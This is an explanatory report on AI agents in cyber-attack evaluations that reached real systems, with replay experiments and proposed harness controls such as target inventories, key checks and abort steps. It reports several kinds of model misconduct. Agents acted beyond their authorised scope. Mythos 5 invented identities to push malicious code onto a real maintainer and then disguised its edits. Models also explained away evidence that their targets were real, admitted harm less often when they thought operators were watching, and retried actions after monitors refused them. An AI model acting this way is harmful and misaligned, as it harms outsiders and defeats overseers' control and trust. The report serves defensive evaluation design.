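A check for internet access would have made no difference in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident, because AISI gave its agents access on purpose. It wanted them to download the tools they needed and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. The agents ran in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. None of them broke out or attacked those systems, but the isolation did not protect people elsewhere on the internet.

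The agents had clearer instructions than those in the Irregular exercises. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. But it didn't specify how they could use the internet. AISI explains that it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a public software project and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI, it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it made a server in its test environment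 reachable from the internet. The server held code for attacking software on the practice network, but the setup didn't work.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one. Mythos 5's rate is far above the one Irregular reports, but the two aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differed too much and AISI's runs influenced one another. One agent left messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

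The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The monitoring was general-purpose, and AISI thinks a system designed to watch the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner.

An allowlist of download sites would have prevented some of the conduct, such as the messages and files that the agent sent through an online transfer service. It might not have prevented the worst of it, because GitHub hosts many of the tools that a hacking exercise needs and a tester might well have permitted it. That entry would have been correct and up to date, and the site's owner hadn't changed. A proxy that permitted only downloads would have offered more protection. So would a mirror, which keeps a copy of the necessary tools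 inside the test network so that the agent doesn't need an outside connection.

### Whether hacking tests need the internet

Irregular defends controlled internet access because it makes tests more realistic. AISI provided access for a similar reason, to measure the most a model could do. If an isolated test underestimates a model, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, which could harm far more people than a stray test would affect.

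This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on how much an isolated test misses, and there seems to be no public comparison of the same exercises with and without internet access. Testers can supply much of what an attacker gets from the internet. They can copy tools and vulnerability reports into the sandbox and build fake company websites with leaked passwords for the agent to find. The internet's variety is harder to reproduce, because testers want to see methods they didn't anticipate, and they can't prepare a simulated service for a method they haven't thought of.

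Open network access can make a test more realistic, but it can also make the score less accurate. When AISI's agents used accounts left by earlier agents, their runs no longer showed what each could do alone. An agent might also find a published solution to the exercise, or spend its time on a real website that has no flag.

The Irregular incidents are poor evidence for either side. The agents had internet access by mistake and were told in their prompts that they had none, so nobody had designed the exercises to benefit from it. AISI's incident is more relevant because the access had a purpose. Its agents mostly used it as intended, but AISI now says it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its hacking exercises. Staff will have to justify internet access each time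 instead of providing it by default.

Anthropic's rules for partners, published on 31 August, also allow exceptions. Hacking tests have no internet access by default, but if a test of a pre-release model needs it, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The rules apply to organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them internally.

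The three organisations agree that some tests may need access, but disagree about how often and under what conditions. Anthropic's condition could be hard to meet because, as Irregular explains, existing monitors flag most of the legitimate attacks in a hacking test as well as the illegitimate ones. False alarms are a bigger problem when real incidents are rare. If one run in 10,000 goes out of scope, a monitor that wrongly stops 1% of normal runs will produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its known incidents, but it already knew to look for those cases.

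Anthropic has since become stricter about its own tests. In October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes less serious cases than the earlier break-ins. For example, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government sites. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that one involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. It also reports that Anthropic had already cut off some of its riskiest hacking tests from the internet, and has now done the same for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop such behaviour.

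Shared industry guidance is still at an early stage. Anthropic told Axios that the UK incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access and would bring together developers, national institutes and independent evaluators. Irregular promised a white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access.

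Anthropic's rules for partners are the most detailed of these public statements, but they include no check of who currently holds an address on an allowlist. This matters little while the tests are offline, because agents can't reach the listed addresses. But if Anthropic restores internet access, its teams may also restore their saved allowlists, and any public address on them could have passed to a new customer during the cut-off.

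## Whether an agent notices that a host is not its target

In the invented example, the target list, the firewall and the health check all treat the booking company's portal as the practice target. The agent examines the portal much more closely than those checks do, reading its pages and the data behind them, so it could realise that the machine isn't part of the test and stop. Anthropic has changed its view of how far testers can rely on an agent to do this.

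In July 2026, Anthropic described its first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. The prompts had said there was no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own after it identified its target as real.

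In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic reported two faults in the models as well. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, because it had based them on the models' own statements.

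The open connection still made the break-ins possible. But the July account suggested that a model would behave well once it understood where it was, and the later experiments only partly support that.

Most of those experiments use resampling. The researchers cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, usually edit something the model has just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. In the longer replays, another Claude model makes up the output of each command, so nothing reaches a real system. If the model behaves differently after an edit, the edit probably caused the change.

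The edits and made-up outputs can't reproduce the original environment perfectly, and many replays start with the model already doing something harmful. Other models graded most of the results, and people checked only some of the grades. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Opus 4.7 knew the company was real

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional company in its exercise. When Anthropic paused the transcript mid-attack and asked the model whether the target was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time.

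The model's explanation was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers. On average, it assigned a probability of 47% to this explanation, 27% to the host being a system built for the exercise, and 25% to the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated company.

Anthropic then replayed the attack with different pieces of added evidence.

| Evidence added to the record | Replays that only read pages or data | Replays that changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass a login | Total acting against the real host |
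|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, or a multiple of 48. If there were 48, the registration record changed the outcome of one replay. Anthropic had expected it to make no difference, because the model had already judged the company to be real. The result shows that a model can attack a host it has recognized as real, though such records could still help a model that is unsure.

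The banner and the note changed the model's behaviour. Some of the pages it still read under the banner were public, so reading them would do little harm.

Opus 4.7 rarely considered permission unless someone raised it. In its reasoning during replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who exactly had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The wording strongly suggested the right answer, so the 100% figure overstates how well the model would judge authorisation if asked a neutral question. Still, the model could evidently reason about authorisation when prompted.

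### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious Python package, usually maintained that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each command output from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described the output as a sign of a real system in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It attributed the output to the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question.

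Some of this gap is reasonable. The prompt gave the model a good reason to expect a simulation, but the copies hadn't seen it, and Anthropic had asked them directly for a judgement. Still, some of the model's arguments during the run were poor. For example, it took the 2026 date on the systems as evidence that somebody had staged them, when the year was in fact 2026.

Anthropic replayed the run from action 67, when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, to test whether better evidence would have stopped it. Adding signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In replays from action 58, the model acted outside the sandbox between 74% and 89% of the time, whether the added evidence looked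 real or fake.

One line of text stating that the host was live on the public internet, and was neither an emulated service nor a replica, worked much better. After reading it, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload one. The line not only established that the host was real but also ruled out a replica, which removed the model's main reason for thinking that the host belonged to the exercise.

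Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", because the model's recent activity seems to override the instruction. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents. The decline is steep for a run of 1,881 actions.

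A scope statement in the original prompt might work better, since the model would read it before starting the task. But Mythos 5 still acted without authorisation in AISI's exercise, even though the prompt named out-of-scope systems. A harness could repeat the reminder before every action, but there seems to be no published test of whether the model would still follow it after a thousand repetitions.

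### The research model's lucky stop

The internal research model checked much more than the other two. It wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that the internet was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

The evidence was somewhat mixed, because the security certificates were genuine but some replies came back implausibly fast and a well-known public storage location was missing. Even so, separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had judged that only 31% did. An agent that investigates carefully can still be wrong if it interprets the results in favour of continuing.

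The model's later retreat from a real company was probably luck, since it retreated within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays, and in none when the company looked fake. When researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it retreated every time, compared with 14% of the time after a neutral opening. Recognising a real target therefore affected the model's behaviour, but it needed a much clearer statement than it usually produced for itself.

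Anthropic doesn't know how long the model would normally have continued. If each stretch of ten turns carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that the model had stopped would reach about 43% after 100 turns and 94% after 500, which still leaves plenty of time to do damage. But if a model that continues once is likely to continue again, it might never stop.

Giving the model a permitted way to quit was far more effective. The instructions asked for a valid reason and promised no penalty. In replays that began when the model found its target gone, it always quit within four turns. When replays began later, as it deliberated about the internet, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option therefore seems most useful early, before the agent has developed another theory about where the flag might be.

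In a further set of replays, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model attacked none of the real hosts, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. Without a way to quit, it could have repeated the original mistake with the next machine it found.

### Asking the agent directly

A harness could interrupt the agent and ask whether its target is real, but the agent may not stop even if it answers correctly. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would still take its next step if it were certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it wouldn't. In 210 of those, it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

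When asked soon after it decided to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers. When asked as it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it did so in almost none. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that operators wouldn't read the answer (27% against 13%). When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

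AISI ran a larger experiment on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project on GitHub. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, meaning tampering with software that other people's systems will install. When a long run exceeds the model's memory, the model writes a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise.

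Mythos 5 continued from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment, and was separately asked about the consequences of the attack. With about four clarifications, it began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs. That is still too many, especially since the summary by then contained both the facts and the prohibition. But the prohibition was far more effective than the 16 clarifications.

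Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But when the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and did in only three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Continuing was also defined broadly, to include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

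The models often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them most. It often cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers have such files in their projects. It also argued that an exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which is the point in question.

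Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion, so they think Mythos 5 was reasoning towards whatever let it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but lacked the information about its training to test the idea.

### How newer models compare

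Anthropic replayed single turns from three of its incidents with newer models. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 23% of the time.

The results were less reassuring when the research model had lost its target and was turning to neighbouring machines. Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Opus 5 had done best on one incident and was among the worst on this one, so a good result with one kind of mistaken target may not carry over to another. Each model also took over partway through another model's run, so the replays may not show how it would have acted from the beginning.

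To avoid that problem, Anthropic and AISI built simulated exercises that each model worked through itself. In one, Anthropic gave the model a capture-the-flag challenge with no solution within the stated scope and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or faking an identity. Anthropic's second test used coding tasks that the model couldn't finish without testing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. AISI used 100 invented hacking scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

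| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in the coding test | Attempt to deliver malicious code in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | Not tested | 32% |
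| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst of these models in every test. Anthropic also calls it the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The absolute rates are much less certain than the ranking. In Anthropic's tests, another model built the scenario as it went along and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. This and the broader definition of harm may explain why Opus 5 scored 31% in Anthropic's test and 1% in AISI's.

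A more basic difficulty is that these environments were simulated. In every run with a severely harmful action in Anthropic's capture-the-flag test, the model had said it believed, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it took the infrastructure to be real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. A model that takes drastic action in an environment it correctly identifies as simulated might behave better on the real internet. But the real incidents show that Mythos 5 could call the real internet a simulation and act just as badly.

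GPT-6 Astra's result is especially hard to interpret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that the model attacked outsiders more often than the two earlier OpenAI models in the table. But according to Järviniemi and colleagues, in 89% of its runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the model thought they would hurt anyone.

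The low rates for recent Claude models may instead be underestimates. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested usually holds back, and these models suspected this much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI's researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

An attack rate of zero can also have different causes. When Opus 5.5 didn't proceed, it mainly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if those obstacles were smaller.

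There is some direct evidence that training can help. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more of the tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, and Anthropic hasn't found a single cause for the bias.

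### What an agent could notice at a reassigned address

In all these experiments, the agent had gone beyond its assigned target. No published experiment seems to cover the case where the instructions themselves point to a stranger's machine, as they would with a stale IP address or a dangling DNS record. An agent would probably find that mistake harder to notice.

An agent can recognise that a host is real without knowing who authorised an attack on it. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, legitimately attack real machines because the owners have agreed. Opus 4.7 identified the host as real but guessed at who had authorised the attack. Its behaviour changed when the record included a refusal of permission, which suggests that agents should check who owns a host and whether the owner has agreed to an attack.

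The banner, the operator's note and AISI's "DO NOT ATTACK" section all forbade access outright. The experiments therefore show that models often obey a clear prohibition, but they don't directly test whether a model would stop after finding out for itself that nobody had given permission.

An agent that checks whether it is authorised to attack a host could still reach the wrong conclusion if the address has been reassigned. In the invented example, the prompt names 203.0.113.25 as the target, so the agent would reasonably conclude that the testers had authorised the attack, and the testers would have thought so too. Anthropic's scope reminder would reinforce the mistake, because it limits the agent to systems "explicitly named in your task", and the task names the booking company's address.

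Giving the agent a permitted way to quit might not help either. The research model used that option because its target had disappeared, but the booking company's portal responds normally. Testers could also let the agent quit when a host doesn't match its description, but the agent would still have to notice the mismatch.

The agent could still notice signs that the portal is real, such as a company name, patients' details or a certificate for the company's domain. Mythos 5 and the research model explained away evidence of this kind, and Opus 4.7 accepted it but continued. A banner forbidding access might stop some attacks if the booking company had one, but a realistic practice target could have one too.

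As Anthropic points out, a target's realistic appearance isn't clear evidence that it is outside the simulation. An agent suspicious enough to stop whenever a machine looked real would abandon many legitimate tests, and the developer might conclude that the model was less capable than it is.

AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". The agent may still catch some mistakes, but it needs something to compare the host with. The prompt in the invented example describes the target only as a deliberately vulnerable web application, and to the agent, a stranger's badly secured website would fit that description just as well.

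## Checking that a target is still the intended one

Human penetration testers can also attack the wrong machine, and their profession doesn't rely on the individual tester to notice. Before a test, the client and the testers sign rules of engagement, a document that lists the systems the testers may attack, the dates of the test and the people to call if something goes wrong. In a template that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2008, the rules also include criteria for halting the test. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide written by practitioners, tells testers to confirm that the client owns the listed addresses before attacking them, and warns that a machine could belong to a hospital or a government agency.

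A human team can do much of this checking once, because a typical test lasts a few weeks. A harness may run the same exercise thousands of times over many months, so it has to repeat the ownership check automatically. It would apply five controls in this order: an inventory of targets, addresses that the testers hold for the whole campaign, an identity check before each run, further checks during the run, and a stop when a check fails. There appears to be no published account of a harness with all five.

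### A target inventory with owners and expiry dates

Microsoft advises customers of Azure, its cloud service, to keep a catalogue of their public endpoints and the people responsible for them. It also tells them to review their DNS records regularly and confirm that the resource behind each one exists and belongs to them. A harness needs a similar catalogue with a few more fields. In the invented example, the testing firm's entry might look like this:

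| Field | Entry | How the harness uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | practice-web-01 | Test configurations name the target by this label |
| Pointer | 203.0.113.25 | The harness copies it into the prompt and the allowlist when a run starts |
| Holder | The testing firm's cloud account | The harness asks the provider whether this account still holds the address |
| Permission | From the testing firm, until 29 May 2026 | The harness refuses to start a run after this date |
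| Responsible person | A named engineer | This person receives alerts and decides on renewals |
| Public key | The key from the day the engineer built the target | The harness uses it to check the machine's identity |
| Expiry date | 29 May 2026 | The harness refuses to start a run after this date |

The second team in the example had its own copy of the address, so an inventory would have helped only if the harness rejected every target without a current entry. With that check, the run on 14 September wouldn't have started, because the entry would have been 108 days out of date.

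The team could then have extended the date and tried again, so a renewal should require the target to pass the same checks as a new run. In this case, the provider would have reported that the firm's account no longer held the address.

AWS's *Threat tactic spotlight* also recommends that customers compare each alias record with the resources in their own account and flag any record whose resource isn't there. Unlike a DNS lookup, this check works even after a takeover. AWS has published a free tool that runs the comparison every 24 hours by default.

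The tool covers only aliases to three of AWS's own services, and the customer has to turn on recording for each of them. By default it wrongly flags a resource that belongs to another account in the same organisation, and it can't check aliases to other companies' services. It doesn't check IP addresses either, but the security company Prowler has a scanner whose *Check if Route53 Records contains dangling IPs* looks for DNS records that still point to released Elastic IP addresses.

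These tools start from DNS records, so they would miss a bare IP address in a harness's target list. Testers have to write their own check for bare addresses, but it needs only a short query to the provider for each one. If a contractor rents the targets, the contractor has to run the query because the testers don't have access to its account.

### Holding addresses and names for the whole campaign

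The testing firm could have avoided the problem by keeping the address until nobody planned to run the test again. In 2024, AWS began charging half a US cent an hour for each public IPv4 address. At that price, one address costs about $44 a year and 200 cost about $8,800. A colleague trimming the cloud bill would notice the larger sum.

Microsoft recommends a delete lock for any resource with a custom DNS entry. Anyone who wants to delete the resource must first remove the lock, which is a reminder to remove the DNS entry too. Microsoft adds that this works only if staff know what the lock means. A similar lock on the firm's address would have given the colleague a reason to ask about it on 12 June.

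Domain names are harder to keep pointed at the intended target, because testers may keep a domain but lose the resource it points to. Microsoft and AWS offer several partial safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Azure alias records | Empty the DNS record when the customer deletes the resource | They support only four types of resource, including public IP addresses |
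| Azure domain verification records | Stop other customers from connecting the domain to their own sites | They protect only names used with Azure's App Service |
| Azure name reservations for classic cloud services | Let only the former holder's organisation reuse a name for a time | Any customer can claim the name when the reservation ends |
| Account-specific names for Amazon S3 storage, introduced in March 2026 | Prevent other accounts from claiming a deleted name | Existing storage can't move to the new system, and the old one is still the default |

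Azure's alias records are probably the most useful of these for a test target with a public address. If an engineer deletes the address but forgets to remove the DNS name, the name stops resolving.

Amazon's DNS service, Route 53, has a safeguard for whole domains. A domain's parent, such as .com, lists the name servers that hold the domain's records. According to AWS's *Protection from dangling delegation records in Route 53*, if a customer deletes those records but leaves the parent's list unchanged, AWS won't assign the same name servers to anyone who sets up that domain again. AWS describes five situations in which it can't help. In one, the customer recreates the records on new name servers but leaves the old servers in the parent's list as well. AWS advises customers to make sure that the parent's list exactly matches the name servers that hold the current records.

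### What proves that a machine is the right one

A stranger's machine can reply and present a valid public certificate, so the harness has to check for something only the intended machine has, such as a private key.

1. When the testers build the target, they create a pair of cryptographic keys. They put the private key on the target and the public key in the inventory.
2. Before a run, the harness sends the target a new random number.
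3. The target signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
4. The harness checks the signature against the public key in the inventory.

Only a machine with the private key can produce the right signature, and the new random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The booking company's portal would return an error page, so the harness wouldn't start the agent.

Common software can already check a target's identity. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, gives every server a host key, and a client can refuse to connect if the key differs from the one it has saved. A program that uses HTTPS can "pin" a key, accepting only that key, whichever authority issued the certificate. Pinning suits practice targets because it works with a certificate that the testers made themselves.

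A shared secret is a simpler alternative. The target combines the secret with the random number and returns the result. The harness does the same calculation and checks that the results match. The harness should never send the secret itself, because the machine at the address may belong to a stranger.

Testers can easily undermine these checks. Many SSH clients offer to save whatever key a server presents at the first connection. If the second team's harness had first connected in September and accepted the key it was offered, it would have saved the booking company's key and treated the portal as genuine from then on. The saved key has to come from the day the target was built. Testers may also copy one disk image, with its key, to 200 targets. A correct signature then shows that the machine is one of the 200 but not which one.

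The harness should check the target, because it only has to verify a signature against a key, whereas an agent may explain away a failed check. An agent that knows about a secret on the target might also mistake that secret for the flag.

The agent can still interfere with the key, since its task is to break into the machine that holds it. It might delete the key by accident, which would make the right machine fail the check. If it copied the key to another machine, the wrong machine could pass. The account check guards against this because the agent can't change the provider's records from inside the target, as long as the testers leave no cloud credentials there.

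The check also has to follow the same route as the agent's traffic. If the harness and the sandbox use different DNS resolvers, the harness could verify the right machine while the agent connects to another. The simplest solution is to look up the name once, verify the machine at that address, and let the sandbox reach only that address during the run.

A matching key doesn't prove that the testers still have permission, because if a contractor sells the server, the key stays on it. In that case, the only protection is the permission field in the inventory, which depends on the contractor telling the testers about the sale.

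### Checks during the run

A 34-hour run needs repeated checks, because the address could change hands after the first one. AWS waits 30 minutes before reusing an address, so if the harness queries the provider every ten minutes to check whether the account still holds the address, it should detect a release before another customer can receive the address.

The margin doesn't apply everywhere. Other providers may reassign addresses sooner, and at many hosting companies anyone can claim a released name immediately.

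Frequent checks would also have caught the research model's dead target. The model took about 250 actions between finding its target dead and scanning the neighbours. At a steady pace, it took between 7 and 22 actions every ten minutes, so a harness that checked every ten minutes would probably have stopped it long before the scan.

### How often to recheck idle targets

Testers also benefit from checking unused targets, because a target is easier to repair in a quiet week than just before a model release. A simple formula shows how the interval between checks affects the risk.

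Let *n* be the number of targets, *h* the daily rate at which each one drifts, and *T* the number of days between checks. The chance that one target does not drift between checks is e^(−hT). The chance that none of the *n* targets drifts is e^(−nhT), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−nhT).

The number of undetected drifts grows steadily from zero just after a check to about nhT just before the next one, so the average is about nhT/2.

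Suppose a firm has 200 targets and *h* is 0.0005. On average, each target drifts once every 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, but one of the firm's targets drifts every ten days.

| Time between checks | Chance of at least one drift between checks | Average number of undetected drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 95% | 1.5 |
| 7 days | 50% | 0.35 |
| 1 day | 10% | 0.05 |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 0.002 |

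A daily check reduces the average time a drift goes unnoticed from 15 days to 12 hours. More frequent checks don't prevent drift, so the firm still has about 37 drifts a year on any of these schedules.

The formula also gives the share of runs that start against the wrong machine, which is about hT/2 if runs use targets at random times and the firm relies on scheduled checks alone. In 10,000 runs, that is 75 with monthly checks and 2.5 with daily ones. A check immediately before each run reduces the number almost to zero.

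But if each run lasts 34 hours, about 7 of the 10,000 will have a target that drifts after the run starts. For long runs, this is a bigger risk than the one left by daily checks. If the harness checks only at the start, the agent will spend an average of 17 hours pointed at the wrong host in each of those runs. Checking every ten minutes cuts that average to about five minutes.

The numbers depend on several assumptions:

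- **Targets drift independently.** In practice, a contractor may delete ten machines on the same afternoon. If every drift came in a batch of ten at the same overall rate, the chance of any drift in 30 days would fall from 95% to 26%, but the average number undetected would still be 1.5.
- **The rate is constant.** Drift is probably more common when a project ends or someone reviews the budget, so testers should run an extra check at those times.
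- **Somebody repairs every fault at the check that finds it.** Many of the website owners whom Liu and colleagues warned about dangling records acknowledged the problem without fixing it.
- **The check catches every drift.** If it missed half of them at random, each would go unnoticed for three times as long on average. Daily checks would still be ten times better than perfect monthly ones.

A check that looks only for a reply passes every time a new tenant's machine answers. Its misses aren't random, so the last calculation doesn't apply to it, and running it every hour instead of every month would not help.

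The value of *h* is invented, since nobody seems to have published a drift rate for test targets. A firm can estimate its own rate by dividing the number of drifts it finds by the product of the number of targets and the number of days it has monitored them.

### Stopping the run

When a check fails, the harness should end the run, because an agent that can continue may find a way around a blocked action. Anthropic tested how "auto mode" in Claude Code, its coding product, would have affected its incidents. Auto mode reviews each action and refuses dangerous ones but lets the agent continue. According to Anthropic, it would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but in a small number of replays the model often tried something similar after a refusal. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a refusal but continued to explore.

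Auto mode would have refused only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. A monitor that judges an agent's actions would have the same difficulty with a stale address, because an attack on a stranger's web application looks much like an attack on a practice one. Checking the target's identity avoids this problem because the check doesn't depend on what the agent is doing.

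Anthropic has since built a stricter monitor for its own tests. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent that attacks the address in its instructions over a permitted connection might not trigger the monitor, so the harness should respond in the same way when a target fails its identity check.

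The harness should cut the network connection first and then halt the agent. Halting the agent alone may leave its programs running, and the research model had put a remote-control script on another company's system. The harness should also keep the logs and machine state for investigation. The UK AI Security Institute took similar steps in July. It ended the tests and quarantined the environments, then disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

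The agent also needs a working way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task before it had touched anyone else's system, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. Testers can catch such a mistake with a short rehearsal in the same configuration as the real runs. A script calls the abort command, and the harness checks that the run has ended and the network connection has closed.

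An attempt to abort should alert a person even if the abort command fails. People also need their own way to cut the connection, independent of the software running the agent.

Time limits can support the abort command if they expire in the right order. The run should end first, then the allowlist entry, then the target, and the testers should keep the address longest. For example, they could limit the run to a hard maximum of 34 hours, the allowlist entry to 35 and the target to 36, all counted from when the target starts, and keep the address in their account for another week. If everyone forgot about the test, the timers would still shut it down safely. In the research model's test, the target expired first and the agent kept working.

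All these limits have to use clock time, with a token budget only as an additional limit.

### Taking a target down

AWS recommends deleting the DNS record first, waiting for its time to live to expire, and only then deleting the resource. A test target needs a few extra steps:

1. End every run that uses the target and cancel any future ones.
2. Mark the inventory entry as retired and remove the target from allowlists and prompts.
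3. Delete the DNS records.
4. Wait for cached copies of the records to expire.
5. Delete the machine or close the hosting account.
6. Release the address.
7. Confirm that the name no longer resolves and that no active configuration contains the address.

Following this order, the testers remove every known way of reaching the machine before they give it up. In the invented example, the firm never removed the pointer from the target list, the allowlist or the prompt.

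The wait in step 4 should begin only after the deletion has taken effect. AWS's *Deleting records* notes that changes generally reach all AWS DNS servers within 60 seconds. Waiting a day or more after that has little downside and allows for resolvers that keep old records too long.

Microsoft suggests putting "Remove DNS entry" on the checklist for shutting down any service. A testing firm should add removing the allowlist entry to the same checklist. It can't remove an address from every archived repository, so it should keep retired entries in the inventory permanently. The harness can then recognise an old address and report the reason for not running the test.

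Testers should set up a new target's address and machine first, then the key, the DNS record and finally the allowlist entry. AWS warns that pointing a domain at its name servers before creating the domain's records there creates a dangling delegation.

AWS also advises against deleting suspicious DNS records automatically, because a false alarm could take a legitimate service offline. It suggests that a person approve each deletion. A harness can safely refuse to start a run without such approval, since a mistaken refusal causes only a delay.

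### Costs and remaining gaps

The main drawback of expiring inventory entries is the staff time needed to renew them. If 200 entries each expire after 90 days, somebody has to review about 800 renewals a year, or three every working day. People may start approving them without checking them, so it helps if the harness runs the checks and refers an entry to a person only when a check fails.

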